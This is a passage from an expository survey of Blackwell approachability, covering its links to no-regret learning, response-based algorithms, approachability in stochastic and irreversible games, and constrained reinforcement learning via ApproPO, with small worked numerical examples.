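Regret matching covers finite lists of actions, while the second reduction of Abernethy and colleagues covers any bounded convex set W. They treat the learner's choice w as the player's action and the cost vector f as the opponent's, and define the payoff as the vector (f·w, −f), which has one more entry than f. The target set is the polar cone of the lifted W.

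A payoff belongs to this target if its product with (1, w′) is zero or negative for every w′ in W. This means f·w ≤ f·w′, so the payoff is in the target exactly when no point of W would have given a smaller loss than w. A player who knew f could always choose a point that minimizes the loss, so the response condition holds and Blackwell's theorem gives a strategy for approaching the target.

To bound its regret, let w* be the best fixed point in hindsight. The distance identity says that the average payoff is at least as far from the target as its product with the unit vector along (1, w*). That product is the regret per round divided by the length of (1, w*), so

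Regret_T/T ≤ (1 + ‖W‖)·d_T.

The two reductions show that approachability and regret minimization are equally powerful, apart from constant factors and the work of finding an action for each half-space. According to Abernethy and colleagues, many researchers had considered approachability strictly more powerful.

### Support functions

Shimkin avoids the extra coordinate. The support function of a target S is

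h_S(w) = max_{s∈S} w·s,

which measures how far S extends in the direction w. The distance to any closed convex set is then

dist(r, S) = max (w·r − h_S(w)), over all w of length at most 1.

In the greenhouse example, suppose the average is r = (27, 74) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·r is 75.4. The largest product of w with any point in the rectangle is 70.4, at the corner (24, 70). The difference is 5, the same distance we found earlier by projection. With the direction (1, 0), which includes only temperature, the difference is only 3.

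The player now looks for an action x_t that keeps w_t·m(x_t, y) at or below h_S(w_t) for every y. The no-regret algorithm receives the cost function h_S(w) − w·m_t, which is convex in w but usually not linear, so the player needs online convex optimization, which generalizes online linear optimization to convex costs. Gradient descent also works here. The same argument as before gives d_T ≤ Regret_T/T, without a factor for the size of S.

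To use gradient descent, the player finds the point s_t of S furthest in the direction w_t. The next direction is w_t + η_t(m_t − s_t), scaled back to length 1 if it is longer. Suppose w_t = (0.6, 0.8), s_t = (24, 70) and the next hour yields m_t = (26, 60). Then m_t − s_t is (2, −10), so the new direction puts more weight on temperature, which was too high, and less on humidity.

The main advantage of this version is convenience. Shimkin's bound for it is 4√2·R/√T, where R is the largest distance between a payoff and a point of S, while Blackwell's proof gives R/√T. Shimkin says that the new analysis has neither the simplest proof nor the best constants.

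### Blackwell's strategy as a no-regret algorithm

The simplest rule in online learning is to follow the leader, which means choosing whatever would have been best so far. Applied to Shimkin's cost functions, this rule selects the direction w that maximizes w·m̂ − h_S(w), where m̂ is the current average. When m̂ lies outside S, this direction is the unit vector from the nearest point of S to m̂, which is the direction Blackwell's strategy uses.

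Following the leader, however, can have regret proportional to T. In Shimkin's example, the target is the single number 0 and the payoffs are −1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. The running total alternates between −1 and 1, so the leader always has the wrong sign for the next payoff and loses 2 in each round after the first. Yet the average payoff after T rounds is only 1/T from the target. The regret is high because each payoff lands far on the permitted side of the half-space. Low regret is therefore sufficient but not necessary for approaching a set.

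To recover the usual rate, Shimkin adds a penalty on the squared length of w, with a weight that grows like √t. The penalized leader has the same direction as before but is shorter when the average is close to the target. Since the player's action depends only on the direction, this is still Blackwell's strategy, but the regret is now of order √T.

The same view yields a faster rate for some targets. If S is bounded and has a smooth boundary, the direction changes little from one round to the next, and following the leader works well without a penalty. Shimkin proves that Blackwell's strategy then satisfies

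d_T ≤ C(1 + ln T)/T,

where C is the product of R, the diameter of the set of payoffs and the maximum curvature of the boundary. For a disc of radius 1/4 in the middle of the unit square, C is about 5.4. After 1,000 rounds this bound is 0.043, which is worse than the 0.030 from R/√T. After 10,000 rounds it is 0.0055 against 0.0096. The result does not cover polytopes, whose corners have no limit on curvature, and random draws of the player's actions bring the rate back to 1/√T.

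### Replies instead of projections

All these methods use the half-space condition. Bernstein and Shimkin gave a method that uses the response condition instead. The player itself computes an opposing action and then replies to it.

The player keeps a list of points in S, one for each round. Let λ be the average of these points minus the average payoff. In each round the player does the following.

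1. Treat λ·m(x, y) as a single score that the player wants high and the opponent wants low. Compute an optimal action x_t for the player and an optimal action y* for the opponent.
2. Play x_t.
3. Find a reply x* that puts m(x*, y*) in S, and add this point to the list.

By the minimax theorem, the actual payoff has a score of at least the value of this game, and the new point on the list has a score of at most that value. The change in the difference between the two totals therefore has an inner product of at most zero with λ. Blackwell's recursion again shows that the length of λ is at most ρ/√T, where ρ is the largest distance between two payoffs. Since S is convex, it contains the average of the listed points, so d_T is also at most ρ/√T.

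In the diagonal game, suppose λ = (0.1, −0.2). The score is 0.1x − 0.2y, so the player chooses x = 1 and the computed opponent chooses y* = 1. The reply to y* = 1 is x* = 1, which adds (1, 1) to the list with a score of −0.1. Whatever the real opponent does, the player's payoff has a score of at least −0.1.

This approach is attractive when replies are easy to find and the set is hard to describe. Bernstein and Shimkin let a designer start from the replies. For each opposing action, the designer names an acceptable payoff that the player can obtain, and the convex hull of these payoffs is approachable by construction. The hull may contain payoffs the designer never approved. In the waiting-and-going game, for example, the convex hull of the two-piece target is approachable but includes the gap between the pieces.

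The algorithm also needs adjusting when some directions have no upper limit, because it pulls the average payoff towards the average of the listed points even if the payoff is already better than required. Bernstein and Shimkin correct this by ignoring the part of λ that points against an unlimited direction. A player may also choose any action while the average payoff is inside S, provided that the player resets λ to zero.

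If the player sees only the realized payoffs, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. With probability at least 1 − δ, the length of λ stays below √(6ρ²/(δn)) from round n onwards. For ρ = √2 and n = 20,000, the length stays below 0.11 with probability at least 95 percent.

The methods differ in what the player has to compute from the target. In every round, each method also requires the player to solve a game with a single score.

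| Method | Computation involving the target | Bound on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Nearest point to the average payoff | R/√T |
| Abernethy and colleagues, with gradient descent | Projection onto the polar cone of the lifted target | (1 + ‖S‖)·Regret_T/T |
| Shimkin, with gradient descent | Furthest point in a given direction | 4√2·R/√T |
| Bernstein and Shimkin | A reply to one opposing action | ρ/√T |

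None of these computations is difficult for a polytope given by a few inequalities, but the choice matters when the target has very many faces or no explicit description.

### Many criteria

The number of criteria, d, affects these bounds only through the lengths in them. If every entry of a payoff lies between 0 and 1, two payoffs can be as far apart as √d, so the bound ρ/√T becomes √(d/T). Getting within 0.1 of the target takes 200 rounds with two criteria and 10,000 with a hundred.

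Abernethy and colleagues work through the example of calibrating weather forecasts. Each day a forecaster announces a probability of rain from the list 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, and likewise for every other value. The payoff vector has one entry for each possible forecast. If p_i is the probability of announcing i/m, and y is 1 for rain and 0 otherwise, entry i is p_i(y − i/m). The target is the set of vectors whose entries' absolute values sum to at most 1/(2m), which allows for rounding. The response condition holds because a forecaster who knew the chance of rain could announce the nearest value on the list.

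To find the right action for a half-space, the forecaster looks for two neighbouring values where the entries of w change from positive to negative, and randomizes between them so that w_i·p_i and w_{i+1}·p_{i+1} cancel. The score then doesn't depend on the weather and is at most 1/(2m). If there is no such pair, the forecaster can announce 0 or 1 without randomizing. A binary search finds the pair in about ten steps when m = 1,000. The ℓ1 distance to the target is of order √(m/T).

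*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) applies Bernstein and Shimkin's method to a vector with still more entries. A learner chooses points from a convex set in d dimensions, and the goal is low linear swap regret. This regret compares the learner's total loss with the loss it would have had if all its past choices had been changed by one fixed affine map that keeps every point of the set inside the set. The payoff vector lists all d² products of an entry of the loss with an entry of the choice, followed by the d entries of the loss, so it has 110 entries when d = 10.

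The target is the convex hull of the payoffs from choices that are best replies to the loss. A best reply is easy to compute by minimizing a linear function over the learner's set, but running a no-regret algorithm over the affine maps themselves is computationally intractable. The response-based method has regret of order d√T, while the previous efficient algorithm for general convex sets had a bound of at least order d⁴√T. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, for large T, there are sets for which every learner has expected regret of at least order d√T.

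Anagnostides and colleagues' general theorem has no explicit d either. Its bound multiplies √T by the lengths of the choices, the losses and the affine maps. To limit these lengths, they first change coordinates using the John ellipsoid, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the learner's set. This step may take a lot of computation, and their efficiency claim does not cover it.

### Several targets at once

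A player who can approach each of two sets may be unable to approach both together, so it is unsafe for a designer with many criteria to check them one at a time. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) proves that this failure can occur even with two one-dimensional targets.

In the diagonal game, for example, the player can approach the original diagonal, and can also approach the other diagonal of the square, where x + y = 1, by making the average of x match that of 1 − y. The player cannot approach both at once, because the diagonals meet only at (1/2, 1/2) and an opponent who always plays y = 1 keeps the average away from that point.

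Hu and colleagues give a condition that rules out such conflicts. For any choice of one half-space containing each target, and any weights that add up to 1, the player must have a single action that satisfies the weighted average of the half-space inequalities against every opposing action. In the example, the inequalities y − x ≤ 0 and x + y − 1 ≤ 0 with equal weights average to y − 1/2 ≤ 0. The player's x cancels out, so no action can satisfy this inequality when y = 1.

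When an oracle (a subroutine the algorithm can call) supplies these actions, the problem reduces to running a suitable online learner for each target. The targets may be infinite-dimensional. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, this is mathematically the same as ordinary approachability with all the payoff vectors joined into one, but their formulation is useful because it shows what must be checked beyond the separate response conditions.

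The main application in Hu and colleagues' paper shows how quickly the number of examples needed can grow with dimension. A predictor assigns probabilities to k classes, and it must be calibrated while its errors show almost no correlation with certain functions of the input. An error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^(k+1) examples, ignoring factors that depend on k alone, so at ε = 0.1 each additional class multiplies the number by ten. The calibration game suggests why. Covering the possible forecasts for k classes to within ε takes about N = (1/ε)^(k−1) entries, and a distance of √(N/T) falls to ε when T is N/ε², which equals (1/ε)^(k+1). Hu and colleagues cite a lower bound which implies that exponential growth in k is unavoidable for methods that rely on these two properties.

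### When the player can only approximate

Every method so far assumes that the player can solve the game with a single score. This can be infeasible if an action is, say, a tour through a large network, because finding the best tour is NP-hard. In *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, Garber and Massalha (2025) ask what the player can achieve with an algorithm that only guarantees an action whose loss is at most α times the minimum, for some α above 1.

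A player who relies on an approximation algorithm cannot count on approaching the original target. In one example, the player chooses x between 1 and α, the payoff is (x, 1), and the target is the point (1, 1). An algorithm that always returns α satisfies its approximation guarantee, but the payoff stays at (α, 1). Scaling the target by α does not help, because the target becomes (α, α), which still differs from (α, 1).

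Garber and Massalha therefore assume that the player never minds a lower value in any coordinate. The new target contains the enlarged set and every point below it, including (α, 1). If the original target is bounded and approachable, and all actions and payoffs are nonnegative, their algorithm approaches this larger set at the rate 1/√T. The constant depends on the lengths of the vectors but not directly on d. The player calls the approximation algorithm on the order of T² times over T rounds. If the opponent's actions are also hard to optimize over, with a corresponding ratio β below 1, the enlargement factor is α/β and the number of calls rises to the order of T³.

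The assumption suits costs, where less is always better, but not a target with lower limits. With α = 1.1, the greenhouse's upper limits would rise only to 26.4 °C and 77 percent humidity, but its lower limits would disappear, so a greenhouse at freezing point would meet the target.

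## Approachability when actions change the state

Blackwell's proof relies on the players playing the same game every round. An action that moves the average payoff towards the target in one round is still available in the next, so the player can always correct the error that has built up. If actions change the state, taking an action with a helpful payoff now may prevent the player from getting helpful payoffs later.

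Suppose a machine is either ready or cooling down. Each hour it is ready, the operator can run it slowly, which makes 1 unit and leaves it ready, or fast, which makes 4 units but overheats it. The machine then makes nothing while it cools, which takes one hour in mild weather and two in hot weather. The opponent chooses the weather. The operator wants an average output between 1.2 and 1.3 units per hour.

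Suppose the operator applies the half-space condition hour by hour. When the average is below 1.2, the condition requires the next hour to yield at least 1.2 units whatever the weather. A ready machine can do that by running fast, but a cooling machine cannot, so the condition fails even though the operator can approach this target. Checking the condition only for a ready machine can also make an unreachable target seem approachable. If the target is 3 to 3.5 units, a ready machine meets the condition by running fast, but a fast hour and the cooling after it average at most 2 units per hour.

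One remedy is to require a suitable action in every state. Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto (2023), in *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games*, prove that Blackwell's strategy still works when the payoff function changes from round to round, provided that the player sees each new function before acting and has a suitable action for every function that may come up. Payoffs that depend on a visible state meet the first condition. But the machine fails the second whenever it is cooling, and so does any system in which the player must accept a bad payoff now to get a good result later.

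### Judging whole cycles

Shimkin and Shwartz (1993), in *Guaranteed Performance Regions in Markovian Systems with Competing Decision Makers*, evaluate longer stretches of play instead of single steps. In one example, a user of a shared computer system wants a fast terminal, adequate computing speed and a short wait at the printer, but would accept a longer wait at the printer if the terminal responded faster. The other users may act in any way.

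The method requires a reference state s\* to which the game keeps returning. A cycle is the period between consecutive visits to s\*. For the machine, "ready" is the natural reference state, and a cycle lasts one, two or three hours.

Let τ be the number of steps until the next visit to s\*. The recurrence assumption, in the form that Mannor and Shimkin use, is that there is a constant N with

E[τ²] < N

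for every starting state and every pair of policies. Even if the player and the opponent worked together, they could not keep the game away from s\* for long. The machine always returns within three hours, so any N above 9 will do.

Shimkin and Shwartz show that if payoffs are bounded, it is enough to bound the mean return time for policies that assign one fixed action to each state, rather than for every history-dependent policy. With finitely many states and actions, the assumption holds if there is no group of states, excluding s\*, in which the two players could stay forever by cooperating. This can often be checked by looking at the transition diagram.

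The payoff of a single round is now replaced by the average payoff per cycle. If the player uses policy π and the opponent uses σ, this is

φ(π, σ) = E[total payoff in the cycle] / E[length of the cycle].

This differs from the expected value of the cycle's own average. Suppose the operator always runs the machine fast and the weather is mild or hot with equal probability. A cycle makes 4 units and lasts 2.5 hours on average, so φ = 1.6. Averaging the two possible rates, 2 and 1.33, gives 1.67, which is too high because hot-weather cycles take up more of the time.

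The sufficient condition has the same geometry as before. For every point r outside the target set S, with nearest point p in S, the player must have a policy π such that

(r − p)·(φ(π, σ) − p) ≤ 0 for every σ.

If so, S is approachable. The proof follows Blackwell's recursion, with cycles in place of rounds. Let r be the average at the start of a cycle, t the number of steps so far, G the total payoff of the cycle and L its length. After the cycle, the squared distance multiplied by the squared time is at most

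t²|r − p|² + |G − Lp|² + 2t(r − p)·(G − Lp).

The expected value of G − Lp is E[L]·(φ − p), so the condition makes the expected last term zero or negative. This is why φ must be a ratio of expectations. If R bounds the distance from a payoff to p, the middle term is at most R²L², and its expected value is at most R²N. Since K cycles take at least K steps, the expected squared distance after K cycles is at most R²N/K.

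The assumption limits the squared return time because the player cannot change course during a cycle, so a very long cycle could carry the average far from the target. For the machine, R = 2.8 and we can take N = 9 in this bound, so the expected distance is at most 0.084 after 10,000 cycles.

### Which convex sets the player can approach

Shimkin and Shwartz recover the full theorem for closed convex targets under the recurrence assumption. A policy is stationary if its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The following three statements are equivalent.

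- S is approachable.
- For every stationary policy of the opponent, S contains a point in the convex hull of the cycle averages that the player's stationary policies can produce against it.
- For every half-space that contains S, the player has a policy that keeps the cycle average in it against every opposing policy.

The second statement is the response condition and the third is the half-space condition, except that a reply is now a policy for a whole cycle. To find a policy for one half-space, the player must solve a stochastic game (a game in which both sides' actions affect the state) with a single score. Under the recurrence assumption, the value of this game does not depend on the starting state, and the player has a stationary optimal policy.

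The machine meets the response condition. If the weather forces a second hour of cooling with probability h, fast cycles average 4/(2 + h), which is at least 1.33, and slow cycles average 1, so some combination of the two averages between 1.2 and 1.3. A target of 1.5 to 1.6 fails the condition when the weather is always hot, because the average then cannot exceed 1.33. As in the repeated game, any stationary opposing policy for which the condition fails also excludes the target, so a convex set is always either approachable or excludable.

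### Steering once per cycle

The approaching policy reconsiders its direction only at the reference state.

1. On each return to s\*, compute the average payoff so far.
2. If the average is outside S, find the steering direction and a policy that solves the single-score game for that direction.
3. Follow this policy until the next return to s\*, however the average moves in the meantime.
4. If the average is inside S, follow any policy until the next return.

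Shimkin and Shwartz suggest that the player can use the freedom in the fourth step to pursue secondary objectives.

The policy is to run the machine slowly when the average is above 1.3 and fast when it is below 1.2. Suppose the operator starts with a fast hour in hot weather. The first cycle then makes 4 units in three hours, an average of 1.33, so the operator runs the machine slowly and the average falls to 1.25. This is inside the target, where the operator may do anything. A second fast cycle, this time in mild weather, briefly raises the average to 1.8 and leaves it at 1.5. Four slow hours then bring it back to 1.3. These swings get smaller over time because each cycle has limited length and so affects the average less and less.

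No stationary policy can keep the long-run average in the target in all weather. Suppose the operator runs a ready machine fast with a fixed probability q. In permanently mild weather the average converges to (1 + 3q)/(1 + q), which is at most 1.3 only if q is at most 0.18. In permanently hot weather it converges to (1 + 3q)/(1 + 2q), which is at least 1.2 only if q is at least 0.33. No q meets both conditions, so the average ends up outside the target in at least one of the two cases.

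Mannor and Shimkin point out that, unless the opponent is trivial, a player may need non-stationary policies to approach a set. They illustrate steering with temperature control, where a heater or cooler has to stay on for a while once it starts. Their controller works like a thermostat that responds to the running average instead of the current temperature, cooling when the average is too high and heating when it is too low.

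### Learning the steering policies

The policy above assumes that the player knows the payoffs and transition probabilities. Mannor and Shimkin wanted an agent to learn to steer without knowing them. An agent can learn to do well on a single score through repeated practice, but the steering direction can change after every cycle. Since there are infinitely many directions, the agent may never practise the same one twice.

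Their multiple-directions algorithm uses a finite grid of directions instead. Let M be a bound on the length of the expected payoff vector at each step. If two directions of length 1 differ by at most ε/(2M), the scores they give to any cycle average differ by at most ε/2. An agent that uses the best policy for a grid direction this close to the true one loses at most ε in total. It loses up to ε/2 because the best guaranteed score differs between the two directions, and up to another ε/2 because its policy is scored in the true direction.

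The agent makes up for this loss by aiming at the ε-expansion of S, which contains every point within ε of S. From any point outside the expansion, the expansion is ε closer than S and lies in the same direction. A policy that misses the half-space for S by at most ε therefore still satisfies the half-space condition for the expansion.

With k criteria, an agent that already knows the model needs at most C(2M/ε)^k grid directions, where C depends only on k. The learning algorithm splits the error ε equally between the grid and imperfect learning, so it uses C(4M/ε)^k directions.

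1. Start one learning algorithm for each grid direction u. Each learner tries to maximize the single score u·m, where m is the payoff vector.
2. On each return to s\*, check whether the average is outside the ε-expansion of S.
3. If it is, choose the grid direction closest to the steering direction and let its learner act until the next return. The others wait.
4. If it is not, act arbitrarily until the next return.

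For M = 1 and ε = 0.1, two criteria require 126 learners, with directions spaced evenly around a circle. Three criteria require at least 6,400, since the directions then have to cover a sphere. The method therefore takes a lot of computation even for fairly short lists of criteria.

The proof separates the learners that the agent uses infinitely often from those it eventually stops using. Each learner in the first group eventually plays almost optimally in its own direction, and from then on the steering argument applies. The early mistakes happen over a finite period, so their share of the average goes to zero.

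This argument requires that each learner eventually comes within ε/2 of the best score it can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. The learning methods available to Mannor and Shimkin for such games require the opponent to keep using all its actions. An opponent might avoid some action for a long time, leaving the agent with no experience of it. Mannor and Shimkin note that the agent benefits as long as the opponent avoids the action, but they leave unrestricted opponents to further study. The speed of convergence also depends on the opponent.

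Their second algorithm needs no grid. The agent fixes the current steering direction for a number of steps, trains a single learner on it, then starts again with the new direction. The speed of convergence does not depend on the opponent's policy, and if ε shrinks slowly enough, the average converges to S itself. In the algorithm's basic form, though, the agent discards what it has learned whenever the direction changes. In a third algorithm, the agent has a few ready-made policies and treats the choice among them as a bandit problem, learning by trial which one best moves the average in the current direction.

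Kalathil, Borkar and Jain (2014), in *Approachability in Stackelberg Stochastic Games with Vector Costs*, also give a learning algorithm for unknown transition probabilities. They study Stackelberg games, in which one side moves first and the other responds, and recover Blackwell's necessary and sufficient conditions for convex sets.

*Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Peng and Zhu, 2020) uses approachability as a new way to maximize a single discounted reward in an ordinary MDP, rather than to steer several criteria into a target set chosen by a designer. The paper sets up a separate game at each state, with a payoff vector that lists the regret for each action, and the agent uses regret matching there. The regrets compare estimates of the long-run reward after each action, so they account for how an action affects later states. When the MDP is known, the average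 of these estimates converges to the optimal values. The paper also gives a version that learns from experience, in which the agent sees only the reward of the action it took. This version updates its reward estimates faster than its policy, so that the estimates can catch up with each change of policy.

### When returns are rare

A reference state is of little use if the game almost never visits it. Suppose a system has 20 components, each independently idle half the time. All 20 are idle together only about once in a million steps, so a player who waits for that state before changing direction almost never changes direction.

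Kamal (2010), in *A vector minmax problem for controlled Markov chains*, therefore has the player hold each policy for roughly a fixed proportion of the steps so far. With a proportion of 10 percent, a policy chosen at step 1,000 lasts until about step 1,100, and one chosen at step 100,000 until about step 110,000. Later in the game, each policy runs long enough for its payoffs to settle near their long-run average, but not long enough to move the overall average very far. The player uses smaller proportions near the target, where the steering direction can change quickly.

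Kamal's player does not have to wait for any particular state, but the method still rules out irreversible actions. It requires the system to be ergodic under every pair of stationary policies, meaning that its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started.

The problem is worse when the state is a continuous quantity, such as a room's temperature. The probability that the temperature returns to exactly the same value at a given later step is zero, and the expected return time is infinite. Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, replace the reference state with a set of states C. A cycle ends when the state is in C and at least L_min steps have passed. The minimum length prevents cycles from ending after one step just because the state is still in C.

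Their counterpart to the recurrence assumption is a drift condition. It uses a function V of the state, with values of at least 1, which can be thought of as measuring how far the system is from C. If the current state is x and the next is x′, the condition is

E[V(x′)] ≤ (1 − β)V(x) + b·1_C(x),

where β is between 0 and 1, and 1_C(x) is 1 inside C and 0 outside. With β = 0.1, V falls by at least 10 percent per step on average while the system is outside C. Inside C, it may rise by a limited amount. The same V, β and b have to work for every policy the agent may use and every policy of the opponent.

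The set C must also be "small" in the technical sense that, after some fixed number of steps, the probability distributions of the state from all starting points in C have a part in common. The state then depends only partly on where in C the system started. Misra and colleagues use the drift condition to bound the mean and mean square of the cycle length, the same bounds that Shimkin and Shwartz needed in the finite case.

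A single actor-critic, a standard design in reinforcement learning, replaces the grid of learners. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters, and the critic estimates how well the policy performs on the current score. The direction that defines this score moves towards the exact steering direction after each cycle, but more slowly than the actor adapts, so the actor's task stays nearly constant.

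The average does not necessarily reach the target. Misra and colleagues prove that its long-run distance from the target is at most the sum of four errors:

- the gap between the actor and the best available policy for the direction in use
- the amount by which even the best available policy misses the half-space condition
- the difference between the direction in use and the exact steering direction, multiplied by twice the largest payoff length
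- an error of H_C/L_min, where H_C limits how much the starting point within C can affect later payoffs.

The first and third errors vanish if the actor and the direction converge, but their convergence does not follow from the bound. The second error remains unless the agent can choose from a richer set of policies. Longer cycles reduce the fourth error, but the agent then changes direction less often.

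They tested the method in a simulated room of 50 square metres with a heat pump. Every 15 minutes, the agent chose among ten combinations of heating, ventilation, humidifying and dehumidifying, while an opponent shifted the outdoor temperature and set the number of people in the room. The target limited the average departure to 0.5 °C from the comfort range and 0.03 from the humidity range, and the average energy cost to EUR 0.20 per hour. The results after 180 simulated days, averaged over 12 runs, were as follows.

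| Method | Distance to target | Comfort (°C) | Humidity | Cost (EUR/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.524 | 0.029 | 0.207 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.116 | 0.612 | 0.020 | 0.195 |
| Mannor and Shimkin, 15 learners | 0.209 | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.209 |
| Maximize comfort under constraints | 0.316 | 0.804 | 0.012 | 0.201 |
| Thermostat | 3.208 | 0.003 | 0.190 | 0.115 |

No method reached the target on average. The new one came closest, missing its comfort and cost limits by about 5 and 4 percent. Its lead over fixed equal weights is about twice the combined standard error, so the evidence for it is moderate. The thermostat did best on comfort and cost, and its large distance from the target comes almost entirely from humidity, which Misra and colleagues multiplied by 20 when measuring distance.

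The multiple-directions algorithm did worse than the fixed weights. Its 15 learners shared 180 days of experience, or 12 days each if divided equally. Mannor and Shimkin's guarantee applies only in the long run. They had suggested training all the learners on the same data at once, which could give each learner more experience.

Misra and colleagues also changed the target on day 120 and restarted the average. The comfort limit fell to 0.1 °C and the cost limit rose to EUR 0.23. The agent adapted to the new target without retuning, and the distance to the target fell for a while before levelling off. They take the remaining distance as a sign that the available policies could do no better against this opponent.

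Misra and colleagues chose a set C that contains every state the room can reach, so the system never leaves C and every cycle lasts exactly one day. The experiment therefore does not test the agent's ability to return to C. This choice makes the drift condition easy to satisfy, but it makes the requirement that C be small harder to meet. A large C can also increase H_C, since a cycle may start in a cold room and end in a warm one.

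### When actions cannot be undone

Suppose a player must enter one of two rooms and can never leave it. The payoff at every step is 0 in one room and 1 in the other. The target is the single number 1/2.

If the player tosses a fair coin to choose the room, the expected average is 1/2 after any number of steps. But the actual average is always 0 or 1, so every run stays at a distance of 1/2 from the target. If the player could choose again at every step, tossing the coin each time would bring the actual average to 1/2 in the long run, and so would choosing whichever room moves the current average toward 1/2. Here the choice is permanent, so a player in the first room knows that the average is too low but can't raise it.

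The recurrence assumption fails because neither room can serve as a reference state, since a player in the other room never gets there. Flesch, Laraki and Perchet (2016), in *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games*, use the same example with payoffs of −1 and 1 and a target of 0. They distinguish the distance from the expected average payoff to the target, which is zero, from the expected distance between the actual average payoff and the target, which is positive.

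The length of the game can also matter. Suppose the player may wait in the room that pays 0 and move to the other room once, at any time. A player who knows that the game lasts T steps can move halfway through and finish with an actual average of 1/2. If the game then continues for another T steps, the average rises to 3/4. The average stays at 0 if the player never moves and tends to 1 if the player does, so no single run stays near 1/2 indefinitely.

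In ordinary repeated games with convex targets, knowing the game's length doesn't change what the player can approach. A player with a good strategy for every known length can play these strategies in succession over longer and longer blocks. This fails when an early block may end with an irreversible move.

Flesch and colleagues study games in which some actions end all further choice and fix the payoff forever. In one example, doctors in a clinical trial compare two treatments and must eventually choose one for all remaining patients. The paper focuses on the expected average, which is the easier requirement in the two-room game. Even then, sets no longer divide cleanly into approachable and excludable ones.

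- If only the player can end the game and knows its length, Blackwell's condition still identifies the approachable convex sets, and the opponent can exclude all others.
- If only the player can end the game and does not know its length, some convex sets are neither approachable nor excludable, even with a single score.
- If only the opponent can end the game, Flesch and colleagues characterize the approachable sets for a player who does not know the length. For a known length, they leave open whether every convex set is approachable or excludable.
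- If both sides can end the game, some convex sets are neither approachable nor excludable even when the length is known.

Some partial results cover the cases between full recurrence and full irreversibility. Mannor and Shimkin note that the recurrence assumption can be relaxed to require only that either player has a policy that guarantees a return to the reference state, though the resulting theorem is more complicated. Without any such assumption, they consider exact conditions extremely hard to find, because what a player can guarantee depends on the starting state. A designer can instead require the approachability conditions to hold from every state, which is sufficient but often too strict. In the two-room game, this requirement correctly rejects the target 1/2, since a player in the first room can guarantee only 0.

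Accounts differ on how far Milman's *Approachable sets of vector payoffs in stochastic games* (2006) extends the theory. Misra and colleagues say it removes the recurrence assumption, but that its policy requires constants a learning agent does not have. Flesch and colleagues say the result applies only to ergodic games and does not describe the approachable sets geometrically. On either account, no policy can make 1/2 approachable in the two-room game in the sense of actual averages, so Milman's result cannot do so.

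Kwon and colleagues show that approachability can still help a player in games with irreversible moves, if the payoff vector describes the danger of making one. The player has a single score and wants a strategy that is nearly optimal in every sufficiently long game. Reinforcement learning typically needs to visit each state repeatedly, which is impossible here. Kwon and colleagues give the player a vector with two entries, one for the score in the current round and one for the risk of getting stuck in a bad state. They measure distance with weights that change over time, to control the two entries at different speeds. This yields a new proof that near-optimal strategies exist, but it does not identify which sets of vector payoffs a player can approach when some moves are irreversible.

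## Learning a policy whose expected measurements fall in a convex set

An irreversible move does less damage if the task restarts afterwards. In the two-room game, tossing a fair coin at the door meets the target of 1/2 only in expectation. But if the game restarts after each episode, the actual average over many episodes also tends to 1/2. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues study tasks that restart in this way in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019). Their algorithm, approachability-based policy optimization (ApproPO), trains an agent until its expected total lies in a convex target set.

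### The feasibility problem

The agent acts in an MDP whose transition probabilities it need not know. At each step i it observes a vector payoff zᵢ, which Miryoosefi and colleagues call a measurement. The long-term measurement of a policy π is

z̄(π) = E[z₀ + γz₁ + γ²z₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, a payoff 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as one now.

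A mixture μ assigns probabilities to finitely many policies, and its long-term measurement z̄(μ) is the average of the policies' long-term measurements, weighted by those probabilities. The feasibility problem is to find a mixture with z̄(μ) ∈ C for a given convex set C. An aspiration planner has to meet the same condition, apart from the discounting, but it starts with a known model.

### How ApproPO works

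ApproPO tackles the more general problem of finding the mixture whose long-term measurement is nearest to C. If C is a cone, the distance identity from no-regret learning gives

dist(z̄(μ), C) = max λ·z̄(μ), over all λ in Λ,

where Λ contains the vectors of the polar cone with length at most 1. Minimizing the distance is then a game in which one side picks μ to make λ·z̄(μ) small and the other picks λ to make it large. The algorithm plays both sides, repeating four steps.

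1. Take the current λ_t from online gradient descent.
2. Have an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm look for a policy π_t that maximizes the scalar reward −λ_t·z.
3. Run π_t for some episodes and average the results to get an estimate ẑ_t of z̄(π_t).
4. Move to λ_t + ηẑ_t, where η is the step size, and project the result onto Λ to get λ_{t+1}.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns the mixture that gives each of the T policies probability 1/T.

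SatisfIA's market provides a small example. Suppose the agent should bring home 4.5 apples in expectation. Let the measurement be the number of apples minus 4.5, without discounting. The target set is then {0}, which is a cone, and Λ is the interval [−1, 1]. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 1/9, four rounds might run as follows.

| Round | λ | Policy found | Apples minus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
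| 1 | 0 | Walk, buy two packs | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | Stay at home | −4.5 |
| 3 | −1/3 | Walk, buy two packs | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1/6 | Walk, buy two packs | 1.5 |

In the first round every policy earns the same reward, so the learner may return any of them. After that, a positive λ rewards few apples and a negative λ rewards many. The last column sums to zero, so the mixture meets the target exactly.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists reinforcement learning in MDPs among the uses of approachability, but cautions that the connection is closer in some uses than others. ApproPO has no outside opponent. Its repeated game takes place during training, and the average over the rounds becomes the probabilities in the final mixture of policies.

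### What playing the mixture means

To use the mixture, the agent draws one policy at random before its first action and follows it for the whole episode. In the example, it brings home six apples on three days out of four, on average, and stays home on the others. Each day's draw does not depend on how many apples it brought home before, so it does not make up for earlier shortfalls.

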